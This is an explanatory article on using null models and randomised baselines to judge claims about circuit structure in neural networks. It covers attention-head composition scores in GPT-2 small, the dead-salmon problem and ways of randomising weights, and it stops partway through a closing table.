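# Null and randomised baselines for claims about neural-network circuit structure

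## What does it mean to say that a circuit's structure exceeds chance?

A null baseline is a measurement of a deliberately scrambled version of a system, used to learn how much of what the real system shows would have appeared anyway. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow, needs such baselines because many of its findings are claims about structure, such as that two parts of a network connect strongly, that a group of parts forms a module, or that a wiring pattern recurs. A number computed on a trained network is not enough by itself to show that a connection is strong, because it has to be compared with something.

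### Networks, circuits and graphs

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which start out random and are adjusted during training. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these models in a way that later circuit research builds on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each moving information from some token positions to others, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms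 the vector at each position separately. A single head uses a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate slices and never interact.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in the text. One common way to find a circuit is to ablate (switch off) components and look for a small set that preserves the behaviour on its own. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, warn that this procedure does not single out one circuit. In their experiments, the overlap between circuits from two versions of a model was sometimes close to a random baseline and sometimes high, depending on whether they compared groups of connections or lists of attention heads.

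To describe a circuit's structure, we first have to draw the circuit as a graph, and there are two quite different ways to do that. One uses only the model's weights and no input text. Components communicate by adding to a shared vector, so multiplying the output weights of an early component by the input weights of a later one gives the "virtual weights" that link them directly. Elhage and colleagues did this for pairs of attention heads in a two-layer model and reduced each product to a composition score, which measures how much the later head reads from the earlier one.

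The other way to draw the graph uses effects on a particular prompt. In the attribution graphs of *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the nodes are mainly tokens, possible outputs and features, which are interpretable units that a second, specially trained network extracts from the MLPs. An edge's weight is the activation of the source feature on that prompt multiplied by its virtual weight onto the target. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, and pruning often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The type of graph affects the choice of baseline, because scrambling the finished edges of an attribution graph tests something different from scrambling the weights behind a weight graph.

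### The four steps of a null test

A researcher first chooses a test statistic, a single number that measures the claimed structure, and a null model, a procedure for generating randomised networks or graphs that keep some properties of the original and scramble the rest. Running the procedure many times and computing the statistic on each result gives the null distribution. The researcher then checks where the real network's value falls in that distribution.

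Suppose a graph contains 105 triangles, where a triangle is three components that all connect to one another. A researcher generates ten random graphs with the same number of nodes and edges, and counts 97, 98, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 102 and 103 triangles. These ten counts are the null draws, and they have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2. The z-score is the observed value minus the null mean, divided by the null standard deviation, which gives (105 − 100) / 2 = 2.5. The percentile is the share of null draws below the observed value, which is 100% here because all ten are below 105.

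Turning a z-score into a probability requires assuming a shape for the null distribution, usually a bell curve. The percentile requires no such assumption, but with only ten draws it would be the same for 105 triangles as for 5,000.

Now suppose the graph has a few hubs, nodes with far more connections than the others. Hubs tend to produce triangles even when the connections are otherwise random. The researcher tries a second null model, which also keeps each node's number of connections, and the null mean is now 104 with the same standard deviation of 2. The z-score drops to 0.5. Both calculations are correct. The graph has more triangles than a typical graph with as many edges, but not noticeably more than expected given its hubs.

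"More than chance" has no meaning until someone specifies the null model. *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* attributes the difficulty to the "given" clauses in a hypothesis. For example, a biologist might test whether males prefer the company of males, *given* how gregarious each sex is. The null model has to include whatever follows the "given". The review *Null models in network neuroscience* describes a spectrum from liberal null models, which preserve few properties of the network, to conservative ones, which preserve many. A more conservative null model is not always better, because it can preserve the property being tested.

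The way a comparison is set up can affect whether a circuit's structure appears to exceed chance. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) asked whether an artificial network wired like a fruit fly's visual system learns better than one with random wiring. At first it appeared to. After five training steps, the fly-wired network had an error of 0.514, against 0.698 for a random graph with the same number of nodes, connections and self-connections. Its average activity was also much lower, at 0.656 against 1.861. But both networks had started from parameters that earlier training had fitted to the fly's connectome, or wiring diagram. When Dhiman started both from the same random parameters instead, the fly-wired network's error went from 0.184 lower than the random network's to 0.002 higher, and the gap in activity shrank from 1.21 to 0.03. That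 small remaining gap changed sign when Dhiman switched to a stricter null that preserved every node's number of incoming and outgoing connections.

The first correction is more convincing than the second. To build the stricter null, Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a graph with about 1.5 million connections. Each swap moves two connections, so at least two thirds of the fly's wiring stayed in place. A null that close to the original would show little difference even if the wiring mattered a good deal. The experiment also covers only the first ten steps of training, but it does establish that the original comparison mostly measured a head start.

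Other connectome researchers have found the same sensitivity. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) tests whether measured wiring is a better starting point for evolution than randomised wiring, and the outcome depends on how the null model treats the boundary between sensory and motor neurons. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) includes a safeguard that is easy to run, called the placebo null. It labels one randomised graph "real" and repeats the whole comparison against another randomised graph generated the same way. If the "real" graph keeps performing better, something is wrong with the test.

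### Why intuition is a poor guide

Even experienced interpretability researchers often can't tell structure from noise without a null or randomised baseline.

Random processes in high dimensions can produce patterns that look structured. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) simulates a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and plots its path along the few directions in which it varies most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The plots show smooth, looping Lissajous curves. This is the predicted result, because the walk's position along the *k*-th principal direction at step *t* of *n* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*). Someone who saw such a curve in the path of a network's weights during training could easily attribute it to the training.

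Even two random matrices of the sizes found in attention heads have a nonzero composition score, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices before they draw their graph.

Dense graphs contain many small patterns by chance. Consider a random graph with 300 nodes in a fixed order and 20,000 edges, each pointing from an earlier node to a later one, which is roughly the scale of a pruned attribution graph. About 45% of the possible edges exist, so any three nodes form a triangle with probability of about 0.45³, or 9%. There are about 4.5 million ways to pick three nodes, so the graph should contain nearly 400,000 triangles. Finding a particular small pattern in such a graph, even thousands of times, is therefore no evidence of design.

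Searching for structure can also produce impressive results by chance, because many measurements report the best of an enormous number of candidates. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, shows this for modules, which are groups of nodes with many connections inside the group and few outside it. In a purely random graph of 200 nodes, where each pair connects with probability 0.02, a random division into seven equal groups leaves about 8 links inside each group. The best division typically leaves about 36. The graph has no modules in any interesting sense, but there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some happen to put many linked nodes together. The remedy is to run the same search on every null draw and compare the best real result with the best random ones.

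### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then used a standard analysis to test each voxel (a small cube of the image) for a change in signal while the photographs were shown. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

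A threshold of one in a thousand lets through about eight voxels in 8,064 by chance, and neighbouring voxels tend to pass together because the analysis smooths the image. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much more lenient threshold. Every major software package already offered the correction, but in the later journal version they found that only 74% of 260 relevant articles from 2008 in the journal *NeuroImage* had used it. At one conference poster session, 9 out of 42 posters had. The study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

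In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and co-authors extend the argument to neural networks. They use "dead salmon" narrowly, for cases where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. Their first example is the language model BERT with random weights. They fed it 300 film reviews and checked whether its internal activity correlated with how positive each review was. Some correlations were nominally significant. A probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, also did better than guessing.

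A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe is harder to dismiss because its success is real. But even random layers preserve some information about the words they receive, and a probe can use it, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the network computed anything about sentiment. To test whether it had, Méloux and co-authors fitted probes to the trained BERT and to 100 copies re-initialised with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the re-initialised copies.

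The same test can also support a claim. In another trained model, Pythia-160m, the word embeddings of place names (the vectors that enter the first layer) accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' map coordinates. Random layers stacked on top reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above that randomised baseline. Training had added something, though a good part of the apparent "world map" was already in the embeddings. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem for extracted features, which often get similar interpretability scores whether the underlying model is trained or random.

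Méloux and co-authors ask researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. This means stating in advance which behaviour and inputs the explanation covers, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to score them. It also means reporting the best explanation's remaining error and how much the explanation varies across seeds and datasets, testing it against explicit null models, and stating which alternatives have not been ruled out. They exempt exploratory work, since its purpose is to produce hypotheses. For other work, the compute required is a weak reason to skip these steps, because several of the nulls they propose need no retraining and at most one pass through the network.

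They also call the comparison with random networks a low bar, and they show why with a toy example. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is "A or B". A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, as does one containing only B. Both could beat any random baseline, and the baseline would give no reason to prefer either. Setting A and B by hand, one at a time, reveals that the network uses both.

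### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"The structure exceeds chance" can mean that this particular network differs from a scrambled copy of itself, that training reliably produces the pattern, or that the pattern matters for what the network does. Each claim needs its own evidence. Comparing the network with scrambled copies tests only the first. However many copies are used, they cannot show that a second training run from a different random start would produce the same pattern, so testing the second claim requires training more networks. Testing the third requires intervening on the network, because a pattern can appear in every trained network without affecting what any of them does.

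The two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues shows how these questions differ. In this one network, they found notable composition, relative to random matrices, between a single first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads (a software bug distorted the original diagram, and they later published a corrected one). On whether training produces the pattern reliably, they write that small two-layer models have this simple arrangement "often (though not always)". To test behaviour, they fed the model random tokens repeated three times, and the second-layer heads attended to the positions that would help predict the next token. That fits their account of what the composition is for, but observing where a head attends is weaker evidence than removing the head and measuring the effect.

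Sheng and Fu studied a model trained to predict steps of formal proofs. They ablated the components that appeared in its circuits for compound proofs but not in those for the corresponding simple ones. Accuracy fell on the compound proofs but largely held up on the simple ones.

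## How strongly would two unrelated attention heads appear to compose?

Two unrelated attention heads in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, would have a composition score of about 0.036. How much the score varies by chance depends on the heads themselves, and a simple random baseline can badly misestimate this variation.

### Three ways for heads to compose

An attention head computes a query at the current token position and a key at every position so far, and attends to each position according to how well its key matches the query. The head then takes a value from each attended position and adds the result to the residual stream. Each head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. Elhage and colleagues multiply these in pairs. The QK matrix combines the query and key weights and determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix combines the output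 and value weights and determines what it copies.

An earlier head can change a later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition changes what it copies, so the two heads act like one "virtual" head that moves information in two hops.

For K-composition, the score is

‖QK₂ · OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ · ‖OV₁‖)

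where OV₁ belongs to the earlier head, QK₂ belongs to the later one, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition, QK₂ is transposed (its rows become columns), and for V-composition the later head's OV matrix takes its place. The score lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying either matrix by a constant leaves it unchanged, so a head cannot score highly just by having large weights.

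### The two-layer result

In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found K-composition between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads, but no significant Q- or V-composition. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, so it writes information about each token into the position after it. The second-layer heads that use this information are induction heads, which attend to a position whose previous token matches the current token and copy the token at that position. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the current token is "Harry", an induction head attends to "Potter" and copies it.

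Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average composition score of random matrices from every score, and remark that most attention heads have much smaller composition than random matrices of the same shapes. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that Elhage and colleagues don't specify how they drew these matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on a public two-layer model, subtracting the mean score of 64 pairs of matrices with entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, and roughly reproduced the original finding. They also set every negative result to zero, which makes the diagram cleaner but hides any pair that composes less than the random average.

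Subtracting a mean is only half of a null test, because it gives no spread to judge the excess against.

Elhage and colleagues also worry that their argument might be circular, because they picked out the induction heads by their large K-composition and then used the same K-composition to confirm what the heads do. To address this, they examine eigenvalues. If a head matches tokens with earlier copies of the same token, the matrix it uses to compare them should have mostly positive eigenvalues. If it also copies tokens, so should its OV matrix. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and their own randomly initialised OV circuits appeared to follow this pattern. In the trained model, the eigenvalues of both matrices skewed strongly positive for every induction head, which a large composition score gave no reason to expect.

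Multiplying one of the weight matrices by −1 flips the sign of every eigenvalue but leaves every Frobenius norm unchanged, so choosing heads by their norms cannot favour positive eigenvalues. The test is therefore independent of the selection, even though both use the same matrices.

They also tested whether many small V-composition effects add up to something important, which scores for individual pairs of heads cannot rule out. They held the attention patterns fixed and removed every path that runs through the values of two heads in sequence. This changed the model's loss only slightly.

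### The bug

Because of the software bug, the original diagram did not show composition scores. Elhage and colleagues had written a library to speed up calculations with products of thin matrices. Some quantities, such as the nonzero eigenvalues, stay the same when the matrix at one end of a product moves to the other end. The Frobenius norm can change, but the library calculated it as if it stayed the same.

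For K-composition, the intended product multiplies the query, key, output and value matrices in that order. The library instead computed the norm of a rotated product, either key, output, value, query or another rotation of the same four. Elhage and colleagues explain that this norm measures how much the later head's query is built from the same subspace that the earlier head moved data into. An induction head has this relationship with a previous-token head, so the faulty measure responded strongly to induction and filtered out other composition.

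In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere, mainly because two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The discovery of induction heads still holds. The claim that the model contains almost no other composition resulted partly from the bug, which subtracting a random baseline did not reveal.

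### Where 0.036 comes from

Let A be the earlier head's OV matrix and B the later head's matrix. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into channels. Each channel reads the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and writes the result along another direction. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so A and B each have at most 64 channels.

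Suppose channel *j* of A has strength aⱼ and writes along the direction uⱼ, while channel *i* of B has strength bᵢ and reads along the direction vᵢ. The signal that gets from one to the other depends on both strengths and on the angle between the two directions. Adding up all the pairs gives

‖BA‖² = Σ bᵢ² aⱼ² cos²(vᵢ, uⱼ)

Now suppose the two heads are unrelated, meaning that one is randomly rotated relative to the other. In a residual stream of *d* dimensions, any direction's squared cosines with the *d* axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. All axes are equivalent under a random rotation, so each squared cosine averages 1/*d*. Factoring this average out of the sum leaves (Σ bᵢ²)(Σ aⱼ²), which equals ‖B‖²‖A‖². The expected squared score is therefore 1/*d*, whatever the singular values are. For *d* = 768 this is 0.0013, and its square root is 0.036.

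The chance level falls as models get wider, so the same raw score can mean different things in different models. A score of 0.036 is unremarkable in GPT-2 small but more than twice the chance level in a model with 4,096 dimensions, where chance is 1/64, or about 0.016.

### Why the spread depends on the heads

The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. A channel's weight is its share of its matrix's total squared strength. The result is steady when many terms have similar weights and erratic when one or two dominate.

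If both heads have 64 channels of equal strength, the average covers 64 × 64 = 4,096 squared cosines. One squared cosine has a standard deviation of about 141% of its mean, and averaging 4,096 of them reduces this to roughly 2%. But if each head has only one channel that matters, there is only one squared cosine, so the standard deviation stays at about 141% of the mean.

The variances and covariances that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive for random subspaces lead to an exact formula for the cases in between. Let s_A be the sum of the squared shares of A's channels, and s_B the same for B. Each is 1/64 for 64 equal channels and 1 for a single channel. Then

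variance of C² / (mean of C²)² = 2(*d* · s_A − 1)(*d* · s_B − 1) / ((*d* − 1)(*d* + 2))

where C is the composition score. With five equal channels in each head, the formula gives a spread of 28%.

These differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion. For example, if a pair of heads in GPT-2 small has a score of 0.038, its square is 11% above the chance level. That is more than 5 standard deviations above the mean if both heads have 64 equal channels, but only 0.4 standard deviations above it, within ordinary chance variation, if each has five equal channels.

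Random matrices with bell-curve entries resemble the first case. Multiplying two such matrices of GPT-2 small's head size gives fairly even singular values, and the squared scores for pairs of these products vary by only about 2.4%. This baseline has the right mean for every pair of heads, but its spread is far too narrow for trained heads whose strength lies in a few channels, so chance variation will look like strong evidence. Drawing more random matrices does not help, because their singular values are all too even in the same way.

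A researcher can fix this with little compute by keeping both trained matrices, placing a random rotation between them, recomputing the score and repeating. Each draw keeps both heads' singular values and randomises only their relative orientation. Percentiles from these draws are safer than z-scores, because a few dominant channels make the null distribution skewed as well as wide. This null still treats all directions in the residual stream alike, so comparing against it cannot distinguish a dedicated connection from two heads that happen to use the same few oversized dimensions.

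The lopsidedness could also partly explain why most heads reportedly score below random matrices. If each head had one dominant channel, about 68% of unrelated pairs would score below the chance level of 0.036, and the median pair would score 0.024. Uneven spectra can therefore explain why most pairs score somewhat below chance, but they can't so easily explain most pairs scoring much lower, because even in this extreme case the median is only a third below chance.

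The bug is another possible explanation. The quantity that the faulty library computed by accident has its own chance level, about 0.010 for heads with 64 equal channels in 768 dimensions. If Elhage and colleagues also ran their random matrices through that library, they at least compared like with like, but if they computed the baseline another way, the bug alone would have made nearly every pair look far below random. Their correction does not address the remark, so the remark is weak evidence that trained heads avoid one another. The idea is still plausible, because each head uses only a small part of the stream.

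### A different denominator

The score can in principle reach 1, but most pairs of heads have a lower maximum because it also depends on their singular values. Two heads with 64 equal channels each score only 0.125 even when the later head reads from exactly the subspace the earlier one writes to. Nick Turner and Jack Strand therefore proposed a tighter denominator. They sort each matrix's singular values from largest to smallest, multiply them in pairs (largest with largest, second with second), and take the square root of the sum of the squared products. This is the largest value ‖BA‖ can take given those singular values. Their score reaches 1 when the two heads use the same directions in the same order of importance.

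This makes the maximum the same for all pairs, but the chance level now varies. The table shows both versions for *d* = 768 and gives the chance level as the square root of the expected squared score.

| Equal channels in each head | Chance level, original score | Maximum, original score | Chance level, Turner and Strand | Maximum, Turner and Strand | Spread of squared score under random rotation |
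| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.289 | 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.447 | 0.081 | 1 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.036 | 1 | 0.036 | 1 | 141% |

A Turner–Strand score of 0.2 is thus well below chance for the heads in the top row and more than five times the chance level for those in the bottom row. Without a baseline, ranking pairs by this score may mostly sort them by how similar in size their singular values are.

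The choice of denominator doesn't affect the pair's percentile in a test against randomly rotated copies. Both denominators depend only on the singular values, which rotation doesn't change, so switching between them multiplies the real score and all the null scores by the same constant.

### Ignoring the singular values

Yamagiwa and colleagues instead discard the singular values. They represent each weight matrix only by the 64-dimensional subspace it reads from or writes to, and measure how much two subspaces overlap.

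The projection kernel measures the overlap between two subspaces using their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to the 64th. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles. It is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 64 when they are identical. If both subspaces are spanned by axes from the same set, it equals the number of axes they share.

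The projection kernel is the square of 64 times the composition score, if the score is computed after replacing each weight matrix with the matrix that projects onto its subspace. Each of these projection matrices has 64 singular values, all equal to 1.

It follows that the null for the kernel is the "64 equal channels" case above. For two random *m*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space, Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a mean of *m*²/*d* and a variance of

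2*m*²(*d* − *m*)² / (*d*²(*d* − 1)(*d* + 2))

In GPT-2 small this gives a mean of 64²/768 = 5.33 and a standard deviation of 0.11. A bell curve approximates the full distribution and closely matched 100,000 simulated pairs. Since the kernel does not depend on singular values, the same null distribution applies to every pair of heads, with no need to match the spectrum.

The kernel is also less sensitive to how the weights are written down. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, by default rewrites a model's weights when loading them without changing the model's output, for example by folding the scaling step before each layer into that layer's weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this substantially changed composition scores in GPT-2 small but left the projection kernel largely unchanged. A composition score and its baseline therefore need to come from the same version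 of the weights, and scores from two studies may not be comparable even for the same model.

A drawback of discarding the singular values is that a direction the head barely uses counts as much as its strongest one. Whether discarding them is an improvement is an empirical question.

### Which measure finds the known heads?

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 9,504 pairs of a head in an earlier layer and a head in a later one. Yamagiwa and colleagues scored every pair with several measures and checked how well each measure's ranking picked out heads with a known role. Most of these roles come from research on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met at the station, and Tom handed a ticket to" with "Anna". They counted 36 of the 144 heads as known, including induction and previous-token heads that they identified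 from attention patterns.

Each ranking's score is its PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when all the right heads come first. The columns show which of the later head's inputs was compared with the earlier head's output.

| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
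| Composition score, two matrices only | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

A quarter of the heads count as known, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.25. The ordinary composition score does only slightly better on average, and all of its advantage comes from keys.

The third row helps explain why the projection kernel does better. The ordinary score for queries uses four weight matrices, two of which, the later head's keys and the earlier head's values, have no direct part in the connection. Using only the output and query weights, and doing the same for keys and values, raises the average from 0.265 to 0.303. Flattening the singular values as well, which gives the projection kernel, raises it to 0.395. For values, though, flattening makes the result slightly worse, and two general-purpose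 measures of matrix similarity, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, do best.

The composition score and the projection kernel differed most when comparing the same type of subspace across heads, such as the keys of one head with the keys of another. If induction heads look for the same kind of information, their key subspaces should overlap. The six induction heads form 15 of the 10,296 pairs, so a random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.0015. The composition score reached 0.066 and the projection kernel 0.685. The induction labels come from how the heads behave on repeated random tokens, so this comparison tests whether weights predict behaviour.

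Over all pairs, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to −0.25 for queries, −0.11 for keys and 0.19 for values. Part of this drop is an artefact of the selection, because a pair with a middling score on one measure can only be included by scoring highly on the other. But many of the pairs that only the composition score ranks highly have small projection kernels. Researchers usually draw their wiring diagrams from the top pairs, so the choice of measure could lead to quite different diagrams of the same weights.

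This does not make the projection kernel the correct measure of composition. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships that the IOI labels do not cover. Their diagrams also miss some known connections, even with the top 30 pairs drawn for each input. For example, the kernel is small between the heads that detect a repeated name and the keys of the heads that use this information.

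Their most novel finding is a hub, head 7 in layer 4, whose output overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads. They found that it mostly attends to the current token. The evidence that it is a hub is preliminary, because their hub scores do not correct for a head's layer, and a head in an early layer has more later heads to connect to.

### A null that rejects too much

Yamagiwa and colleagues also used the random-subspace null to compare types of connection. Each of a head's four weight matrices can be paired with each of another head's four, which gives 16 pairings. For each pairing, they collected the projection kernels of all head pairs and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the distribution of these values differed from the null.

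The divergence was large for the earlier head's output paired with the later head's queries, keys or values, the pairings that carry information forward. It was also large for matrices of the same type, with query–query the largest of all, and for queries paired with keys. It was small for the other pairings, and smallest for the earlier head's values paired with the later head's output. This last pairing is a natural control because an earlier head can't receive a later head's output in the model's forward pass, so there should be no communication between them in that direction.

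But even the control does not fit the null. Its distribution has roughly the predicted shape but a noticeably different spread. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore warn against using the null to test whether differences between pairings are significant, and recommend building a baseline from the observed weight matrices instead.

Their warning should be taken seriously because this null makes statistical significance very easy to reach. Its mean is 5.33 and its standard deviation is 0.11, so any kernel above about 5.7 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. But the null preserves only the sizes of the network's matrices. Training could give all heads a mild bias toward the same part of the residual stream, and many pairs would then differ from random subspaces even if no pair had a specific connection. Pairing earlier values with later outputs would provide a more demanding baseline,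 since it uses the same trained weights. With any baseline, testing 9,504 pairs requires a correction for multiple tests.

### Connections that use one or two directions

All the scores so far describe a pair of heads with a single number, which can hide a narrow connection. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research on the IOI task had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than a known head paired with a random one.

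They then split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 channels and scored each channel against the later head. One of the pairs consists of an inhibition head, which signals which name to avoid, and a mover head, which copies a name to the output. When the inhibition head was head 6 in layer 8, one channel scored 5 standard deviations above the average channel and far above the whole matrix. The other inhibition heads had similar outliers. A head that detects repeated tokens composed with the inhibition heads mainly through two channels.

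A whole-matrix score can miss a single connected channel, because the squared score is an average of the channels' squared scores, weighted by each channel's share of the squared strength. Suppose the 64 channels are equally strong, one has a squared score ten times its chance value, and the other 63 are at chance. The average squared score is then (63 + 10)/64, or 1.14, times its chance value, so the score rises only from 0.036 to 0.0385, about 7%. The rise is even smaller if the connected channel is weaker than the rest, as it may be. A 7% rise would stand out if the scores of real pairs varied by 2%, but not if they vary by 28%.

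The projection kernel should in principle be better at detecting a weak channel, because it counts every direction equally. If two subspaces share exactly one direction and are otherwise random, the expected kernel is about 6.17, nearly 8 standard deviations above the mean for random subspaces. However, trained weights do not follow that null, and a partly shared direction adds less to the kernel.

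Merullo and colleagues compare the standout channel with the other 63 channels of the same head. This is a sensible within-model baseline, but it isn't randomised. The standout channel is also the highest-scoring of 64, so some of its lead is due to selection. A direct comparison would be with the highest channel score from each of many random rotations of the later head.

Their stronger evidence comes from changing the model. They measured how much more the mover head attends to the correct name than to the wrong one. Deleting the highest-scoring channel from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although the effect was weak for one of the four heads. When they kept only the highest-scoring channel in each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only each head's strongest channel, the one with the largest singular value,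 it fell to 0.04. This second test is a good control because it keeps the same number of channels and changes only how they are chosen. It also shows that a head's strongest channel need not be the one that carries the signal.

The method has clear limits. Merullo and colleagues found outlying channels for Q- and V-composition but not for K-composition, the only kind that stood out in the original two-layer model. In the K-composition example they tested, a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2 small, no channel was dominant. They also started from a circuit that other researchers had already worked out. They recovered much of the IOI circuit from the weights alone, but only after choosing an inhibition channel as the starting point. In a second model, Pythia-160m, they had to find the inhibition head through experiments on prompts before they saw the same pattern of a single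 dominant channel.

Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. They therefore have no single QK matrix to multiply, so the standard Q- and K-composition scores do not apply. Merullo and colleagues suggest using the query and key matrices separately. The projection kernel already does this, but Yamagiwa and colleagues have not tested it on such models.

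Any composition score computed from weights alone can be ordinary for two heads that communicate heavily on certain prompts, because the channels they use may be idle the rest of the time. Franco and Crovella (2024) identify this limit in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They split the later head's QK matrix into channels and examined how much each one contributed when GPT-2 small processed IOI prompts. They typically needed 20 or fewer of the 64 channels, and often just two or three, to explain how strongly a head attended from one token to another, but which channels mattered depended on the input.

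Newer methods trace composition on individual prompts instead. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) divide the credit for a prediction among a model's components in a single run and label each path as Q-, K- or V-composition. On the IOI task, their method recovered three composition connections in GPT-2 small. The 1/*d* chance level does not apply to such scores, because they depend on the model's activations as well as its weights.

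## What should a randomised network keep, and what should it destroy?

A null model should keep whatever could produce a pattern for uninteresting reasons and destroy the thing the claim is about. Several standard methods randomise a network's weights, and they keep very different things.

### The recipes

The most drastic method is fresh initialisation: drawing new weights from the distribution the network started with and leaving them untrained. The Pythia language models' published checkpoints include the weights from before the first training step, so there is no need to draw new ones for those models. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether training changed the statistic. But training also changes the sizes of the weights, which alone can shift many statistics.

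Matched Gaussian weights control for weight size. Heap and colleagues replaced the weight matrices of Pythia models with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained token embeddings and another replaced those too. On several measures, these networks resembled the trained model more closely than the original untrained model did, and they suspect this is because the weight sizes were matched.

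Permuting the entries within each matrix keeps the exact set of weights, including zeros and extreme values, and changes only their positions. For the OV matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices, the shuffle has to be applied to the thin matrices before multiplying them. In GPT-2 small, the OV matrix has 768 × 768 entries but only 64 channels because of how it is built, and shuffling its entries directly spreads its strength over all 768 channels. If this is done to both heads, the formula from the previous section gives a spread in the squared composition score of about 0.2% instead of 2%, which makes ordinary pairs of heads look extraordinary.

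The random rotation described in the previous section has to act on the residual stream between the two heads. Rotating the earlier head's inputs instead leaves the composition score unchanged.

A gentler version flips the sign of each residual dimension between the two heads with probability one half. This is an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection), so it preserves the singular values. It also preserves each head's norm on every residual dimension.

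Re-pairing keeps every head intact and changes only which heads are paired. For example, a researcher could replace the earlier head with each of the others in its layer. In GPT-2 small this gives only 11 null draws, so the smallest possible empirical p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08. Taking heads from other layers gives more draws, but those heads may differ in other ways.

The last recipe is to train the same architecture on scrambled data, for instance by assigning labels at random or shuffling the words in each text. The network is still trained but has no real task to learn. This recipe takes the most compute, and the resulting network isn't perfectly matched to the original either, since memorising random labels may need larger weights than learning a rule.

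| Recipe | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it can test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture and starting scale | Everything training added, including weight sizes | Training changed the statistic |
| Matched Gaussian weights | Each matrix's mean and variance | Extreme weights, singular values, alignment between matrices | The statistic reflects more than overall weight size |
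| Permuted entries | Each matrix's exact set of weights | Positions of the weights, and so the singular values and the norm of each dimension | The statistic depends on where the weights sit |
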